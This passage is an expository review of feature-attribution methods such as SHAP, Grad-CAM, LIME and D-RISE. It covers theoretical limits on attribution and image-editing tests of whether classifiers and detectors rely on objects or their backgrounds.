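*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved a more general limit, which applies to any attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the right total. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

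The theorem concerns how the score changes when a feature moves within some range around its present value. Suppose the feature is a pixel with a brightness of 0.8, the fill has a brightness of 0.3, and the range is 0.7 to 0.9. One model's score is 0.6 throughout this range. Another model's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 across it, passing through 0.6 at 0.8. Both models give a score of 0.2 when the fill replaces the pixel. The pixel's SHAP value is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both, although only the second model responds to small changes in brightness within the range.

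Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour inside the range and any attribution, some model has both, because one can adjust its scores outside the range until they produce that attribution. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to the feature, and it detects each responsive model with a probability of at least 90%. For some unresponsive models, the rule will then raise a false alarm with a probability of at least 90%, so in the worst case it is no better than flagging models at random 90% of the time.

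The theorem has two main conditions:

- Some of the fill values must lie outside the range in question. The range itself need not be small.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include any behaviour inside the range, combined with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to two practical questions. The first is whether someone, such as a loan applicant, should raise or lower a feature to get a higher score. The second is whether the score is sensitive to a feature that should not matter, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

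SHAP values are still meaningful under the theorem. In the example with a single pixel, the value of 0.4 is exactly the drop in score when the fill replaces the pixel. But the value does not show how the model responds to anything other than the fill. This matters for background tests because a SHAP map with a black fill compares the road with black, while a developer wants to know how the model responds to grass, sand and snow.

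The guarantee also fails only in the worst case over all models in the class, including many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a family of simple one-feature models with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the score's change in a quarter to a half of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP predicted the effects about as well as chance. This is weak evidence about maps of whole regions, because SHAP hid groups of pixels while the test varied one pixel at a time. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to chance on the images, so completeness and linearity can't be the only cause of SHAP's poor result.

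Their remedy is to ask the model directly. One tries random values within the range and checks whether the score ever changes by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. With $n$ tries, the probability of detecting a sensitive model is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the range and $L$ is a limit on how fast the score can change. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tries give 92%, with no false alarms. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features: for ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

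The theorem limits what one can infer from SHAP values, even though SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey later summarise it inaccurately as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation of a prediction informative if the models that give both that prediction and that explanation are collectively less able to fit random labels than all models that give that prediction. By this standard, interventional SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow ones. They conclude that a developer should supply more than an explanation for one input, for instance a guarantee that the model is simple or robust. Their proofs are for tabular data, and they leave image classification to future work.

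Both results depend on assuming little about the model. In the experiment with randomly labelled birds, SHAP placed more attribution on the watermark as the network learned to use it, so maps of trained networks can be informative. But this is an empirical finding about certain networks and cues, and the four properties of the Shapley value do not guarantee it for others.

### Where, but not what

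A SHAP map gives a number for each position, and several kinds of evidence can share a position. Suppose all the attribution lies on the door of a red taxi. The classifier may use the outline of the door, the red paint, the texture of the metal or a watermark printed across it. Hiding the door removes all four. SHAP uses only the scores of copies of the image in which the door is either fully visible or fully hidden, so four classifiers that each use a different one of these features get the same map if their scores on those copies match.

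Smaller regions can separate a watermark from the rest of the door, provided that someone checks what the brightest region contains. A location score would miss the watermark, just as it would miss a planted marker inside the box. Colour and texture are harder to separate because they occupy the same pixels. DeepSHAP gives separate values for red, green and blue, but these do not reliably separate colour from texture. If the value for red is high, the classifier may be responding to red paint or to an edge that is strongest in the red channel.

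The Shapley formula does not require the parts to be regions, however. One can treat properties of the object as the parts, if there is a way to remove each one. For example, turning the taxi grey removes its colour, and shuffling small patches of it destroys most of its shape. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| Version of the taxi | Score for "taxi" |
|--|--|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Grey | 0.85 |
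| Shuffled | 0.30 |
| Grey and shuffled | 0.10 |

Colour adds 0.05 to the intact taxi and 0.20 to the shuffled one, so its SHAP value is 0.125. Shape adds 0.60 with colour and 0.75 without it, so its value is 0.675. A map of regions cannot show this difference between colour and shape. But shuffling also creates new edges, much as a flat fill does, and the values depend on the method used to remove each property.

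Other methods, such as TCAV, look for human concepts inside the network. Sarpong and Commey treat this work as a complementary research programme, separate from feature attribution. TCAV users have to name the concept, so someone who has not thought of the watermark will not test for it.

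## Do location scores agree with what happens when the image is changed?

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on an object by editing the photograph and recording how the score changes. This doesn't require a saliency map, so they can compare the result with a map to check whether a high attribution share goes with strong reliance on the object. Several studies have collected both kinds of evidence, and the two agree only in part.

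### Three edits and their controls

An edit always changes more than the developer intends. Cutting out a car and pasting it elsewhere leaves an artificial edge, and resizing the new background blurs it. It is therefore better to compare an edited photograph with another edited photograph than with the original:

| Edit | Compare with | The difference measures |
|--|--|--|
| Keep the car and replace the road with a background from another class | The same car on a different background from its own class | How much the model uses class information in the background |
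| Keep the road, remove the car and fill the hole | The same photograph with a hole of the same size and shape elsewhere, filled the same way | How much the model needs the car |
| Move the car to an unusual scene, such as a beach | The car pasted back onto its own surroundings | How well the model recognises the car outside its usual context |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the first comparison for a measure called background focus:

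$$BF = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy when each object gets a new background from its own class, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the original photographs right, 84% with same-class backgrounds and 74% with random ones. Of the 16-point drop in accuracy, 10 points come from changing the class of the background. The other 6 come from the editing, or from details that only the original background had.

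A model can keep part of its score even after an object is perfectly removed, because the background can also indicate the class. To avoid edge effects, *Corner Cases* (2025) widened each object's outline before filling the hole, but the filled backgrounds still contained cues that helped models predict the class. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 models tested named the class from the background alone more often than chance.

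*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) uses two controls when placing objects in new scenes. One shows the object on flat grey. The other pastes the object back over its own surroundings, cropped and resized in the same way as the new backgrounds. If the score already falls on this second image, the processing caused that drop, not the new scene. Trying many scenes and reporting the worst one would produce a large drop partly by chance, so the study uses half of its classifiers to choose the hardest pairing of object and background and the other half to measure the drop. It then measures the drop again on different photographs.

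The edits should use a different fill from the SHAP map. If black patches disrupt the model's predictions, they distort both the map and the test, and the two may agree only because they share that distortion. Replacing the object and the background together is also useful, because a classifier that can rely on either one keeps its score when only one is replaced.

### Can the edit itself cause the change?

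When part of an image is altered, the model's score may fall because the image looks unnatural, not because evidence was removed. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) raises this objection to blacking out regions and instead adds random noise, which leaves the content partly visible. For one class, noise on the spurious features lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on the object's own features lowered it by at most 4.6%. Both regions got the same kind of noise, so the unnatural look alone can't easily explain the difference.

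*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) gives an example of a misleading edit. In a photograph of a spider on its web, a classifier labelled separate patches of the image, calling those on the spider "garden spider" and those around it "spider web". When a mask covered the spider, the labels of the surrounding patches changed to "garden spider", as if the web were a cue for the spider. The control was a copy of the photograph with the spider inpainted away. The classifier correctly labelled its patches "spider web", but adding the same mask in the same place changed the labels to "garden spider" again. Since the copy had no spider to cover, the mask itself caused the change.

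A control can also overturn the conclusion of a deletion test. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) tested five saliency methods, not including SHAP, on a classifier that looks for polyps (growths in the bowel) in colonoscopy images. For 172 images with confident scores, they replaced the 20% of pixels with the highest attributions with an average colour. The raw score for "polyp" fell by an average of 0.52 to 1.69, depending on the method. When they replaced a random 20% of the pixels instead, the score fell by 1.91, more than with any of the maps, so the drops don't show that the maps mark evidence the classifier needs.

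The maps may still be useful, because deleting random pixels can leave small holes all over the image, including in the polyp, whereas a map usually marks a compact area. A fairer control would match the shape of the deleted area as well as its size.

In the full set of 1,000 images, Eigen-CAM's maps overlapped the polyps most, yet deleting the pixels they ranked highest raised the score slightly on average. Counting errors was more informative, because it showed that the classifier probably relies partly on dye. In 702 of the 721 training images with polyps, doctors had raised the polyps and coloured them with dye. On the test images, the classifier found 146 of 149 dyed polyps but only 2 of 6 ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were on dyed tissue.

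The best reply to the objection is to alter the image in several ways, each with a matched control. Black patches, noise and new backgrounds are unnatural in different ways, so if all of them lower the score by much more than their controls do, the missing evidence is the most likely cause. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, accuracy on cut-out objects varied little between black, white and noise backgrounds. A score that stays high after an edit is also easier to interpret than one that falls. Artificial edges usually make recognition harder, so a model that still recognises a car moved from a road to a beach probably does not depend on the road.

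### Detectors

After an edit, a detector may still find another object of the same class, so the test has to specify which detection counts. The ordinary deletion score uses the highest confidence for any object of the target's class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) proposes D-Deletion, which counts only detections of that class that also overlap the target's box by more than a set amount. Lower is better on both scores. In photographs of a battery assembly table, D-RISE maps for individual batteries scored 0.03 on D-Deletion but 0.62 on the ordinary score, because other batteries were still visible.

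On the battery photographs, LIME scored better on location and D-RISE scored better on deletion. LIME had an average attribution share of 16.0%, against 4.2% for D-RISE, but D-RISE had a D-Deletion score of 0.034, against 0.084 for LIME (lower is better). On photographs of people working beside a robot arm, LIME was better on both scores for the people. For the robot's small gripper, LIME again had the higher attribution share, but D-RISE had a much better D-Deletion score (0.006 against 0.032). LIME hides fairly large superpixels, which suit a person better than a gripper. Both samples are very small, with 7 battery photographs and 18 test photographs of the robot.

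In their drone photographs of harbour seals, Zhou and colleagues measured where the attribution lay and also what happened when they altered the seals. Of the pixels with medium or high attribution, 68% lay inside the boxes with LayerCAM, 59% with HiResCAM and 49% with LIME. For the edits, they repeatedly altered whichever piece of the seal lowered the detector's confidence most. They did this with three kinds of alteration:

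| Alteration | Detections lost | Average fall in confidence |
|--|--|--|
| Flat colour | 97% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 |

An appendix reports a 100% success rate for black patches, higher than any of these. But the rate had to be 100%, because it counts only the 40 of 76 images in which the edit succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' contours and not on shortcuts from the context. Their edits support only the claim about contours. Every edit altered the seal or a thin ring around its box, so the edits show that the detector depends on the seal, but not whether it also uses the ice. The LIME maps can't show this either, because the version of LIME in this study suppresses attribution far from any detection.

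Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the missing background test in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. They used a different detector, YOLOv9, which they had also trained on drone photographs from Glacier Bay, and 44 test photographs with confident detections. When they replaced the seals with inpainted ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 photographs. When they pasted the seals onto 15 generated scenes, such as a forest, a desert and an office, it found nothing in only 42 of the 660 composites.

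The count of 42 failures may be too low. A composite counted as a failure only if no detection remained anywhere in it. But the detector also labelled some clouds and studio objects as seals, so if it missed the real seal and labelled a cloud as one, the composite still counted as a success. Matching detections by position, as D-Deletion does, would have avoided this.

Failures were most common on beaches, with 14 out of 44. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues describe no control in which the seals were pasted back onto their own ice. However, the same pasting caused almost no failures in the desert and city scenes, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the failures on beaches.

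In the 8 photographs that still had detections after the seal was removed, the detector was fairly confident. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.108 for these detections, but a detection had to reach 0.40 to count. The figure makes sense if it averages all 44 photographs and counts those without detections as zero, in which case the remaining detections averaged about 0.59. Some of these detections may have been of other seals, since removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour.

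Both kinds of evidence indicate that the seal matters most, but they differ on how much its surroundings matter. With the first detector, a third to a half of the strongly highlighted pixels lay outside the boxes, but the second detector rarely stopped detecting a seal when its surroundings changed. If the two detectors behave alike, much of the attribution outside the boxes is an error in the maps. Testing this would require both measurements on one detector, preferably for each photograph. Zhou and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether the detector relied least on the seals with low attribution shares.

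### Comparisons across models

Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, found much closer agreement. They studied networks that search a collection for photographs of the same kind of item. They trained five networks on each of three collections (cars, birds and eBay products), then replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with stock images. They also computed saliency maps with a method made for such networks and corrected the attribution share $s$ for the area share $a$:

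$$\text{score} = \frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

A uniform map gets 0 and a map entirely on the object gets 1. Kobs and Hotho then trained a second set of networks on photographs with random backgrounds, to make them rely less on the background. Each cell gives the range over the five networks:

| Photographs | Training | Search accuracy lost after the swap | Attribution score |
|--|--|--|--|
| Cars | Standard | 13–16% | 0.49–0.52 |
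| Cars | Random backgrounds | under 1% | 0.50–0.56 |
| Birds | Standard | 36–40% | 0.24–0.26 |
| Birds | Random backgrounds | 14–20% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Products | Standard | 82–89% | 0.07–0.13 |
| Products | Random backgrounds | 24–28% | 0.26–0.31 |

Kobs and Hotho report the first loss as around 20%, but their figures show 13% to 16%. With standard training, the three collections rank in the same order on both measures. The new training reduced the loss in all 15 comparisons and raised the attribution score in 14 of them.

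But the score does not correspond to a fixed amount of reliance. Bird networks trained on random backgrounds lost about as much as standard car networks, although their scores were about 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. With an attribution threshold of 0.4, only one of the two groups would have passed. Some of the loss in the standard networks may also come from the pasting, since only the other networks were trained on pasted images.

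When Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, compared different networks on the same photographs, they found less agreement. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of each object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the accuracy in each case. From these they calculated relative foreground sensitivity:

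$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If a network gets 90% right with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the gap is 20 points out of a possible 40, so the value is 0.5. If it gets 60% and 40% instead, the gap is still 20 points but out of a possible 100, so the value is 0.2.

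This sensitivity differed a lot between networks, but the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar for all of them. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, were the least sensitive to the object, yet their maps aligned well with it. These ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the backgrounds instead of adding noise. Both alterations therefore revealed a dependence on the background that a location test would have missed.

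The maps were more useful for comparing classes than for comparing networks. Ships and birds had low foreground sensitivity, and sorting the photographs by how well the maps matched the outlines turned up many with attribution on water or branches. The maps may be less useful for comparing networks because Grad-CAM behaves differently on different architectures. For example, its maps are patchier for transformers.

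*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) examines whether saliency maps that lie on the object also do well on insertion and deletion, using 12 networks and 9 saliency methods on ImageNet. For correctly classified photographs, two location scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other, but their correlations with insertion and deletion were close to zero, between −0.09 and 0.18. However, the study pools ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and it suggests that insertion and deletion may partly reflect how confident each network is in general. Such differences between networks could hide a relationship that exists within each one.

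### Moving the maps onto the tumour

When Akter and colleagues changed how a network was trained, its maps moved towards the tumours but did not become clearly more faithful. They trained ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so that no patient's scans were in both training and test. They trained one version of the network in the standard way and another with an extra objective, which rewards the network if its Grad-CAM map changes in step with the scan under cropping or flipping. Neither version used tumour outlines in training.

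| Measure | Standard training | Extra objective |
|--|--|--|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Attribution share | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both location scores improved by more than they varied between the five groups. Insertion improved and deletion got worse, each by 0.05, which is less than their standard deviation across the groups. The tumour types also gave conflicting results for insertion and IROF, a form of deletion that removes whole superpixels in order of their average attribution. For meningiomas, insertion got worse and IROF improved, while for gliomas, insertion improved and IROF got worse.

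The insertion score improves and the deletion score worsens, possibly because each column describes a different network. If the second network generally gives higher probabilities to partly hidden scans, the areas under both curves rise, even if its maps are no better or worse. A larger area counts as better for insertion but worse for deletion. Akter and colleagues do not test this explanation.

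The maps were made with Grad-CAM, and the extra objective acted directly on them, so the size of these changes can't be assumed to hold for SHAP. SHAP maps of the same networks might have moved much less. Studies using SHAP still need separate evidence of what the network relies on, because location scores compare a map with an object's outline in the same way for both methods.

Akter and colleagues did not test the network on images with the tumours removed, which would give the most direct evidence. If the network still predicted the right tumour type, this would support the suspicion that it uses the anatomy or the choice of slice.

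### Fill, target class and region size

The result of a deletion test can depend on the fill as much as on the map. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods, not including SHAP, on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three of these replaced the pixels, and the fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patch altogether. These are the deletion scores for a random order of patches and for Grad-CAM (lower is better):

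| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM |
|--|--|--|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance with a black fill but far better with attention masking, although the maps are the same. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans and seem to have disrupted the model wherever they were. A random order scored 0.355, close to the 0.33 a model would get if it always divided its confidence equally among the three classes.

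Poolpol and colleagues write that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but the same two methods led with every fill. These were Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and their scores were never more than 0.01 apart. The model was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the results may differ for a more accurate model.

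The choice of target class had a large effect too. Grad-CAM normally makes a map for one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order. Some methods, such as plain attention maps, do not target a class. A SHAP map explains the score for one class, so a deletion test would favor it over these methods for a reason that has little to do with how it computes attributions.

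Over the whole test set, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and tied for the best deletion score. Someone judging by location in a malignant example would probably have ranked it last, because all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion and Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others.

Poolpol and colleagues mention region size as another choice that can affect results, but they do not vary it. Andres and colleagues varied it for D-RISE on the photographs of people and the robot. When they made the masks from a 4 by 4 grid instead of a 16 by 16 grid, the attribution share rose from 10.7% to 12.4% and the ordinary deletion score improved from 0.20 to 0.05. D-Deletion, which follows the target object, worsened slightly, from 0.044 to 0.050. Andres and colleagues explain that coarser masks tend to highlight a larger area around the target, so the higher share does not mean that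 the detector relied more on the object.
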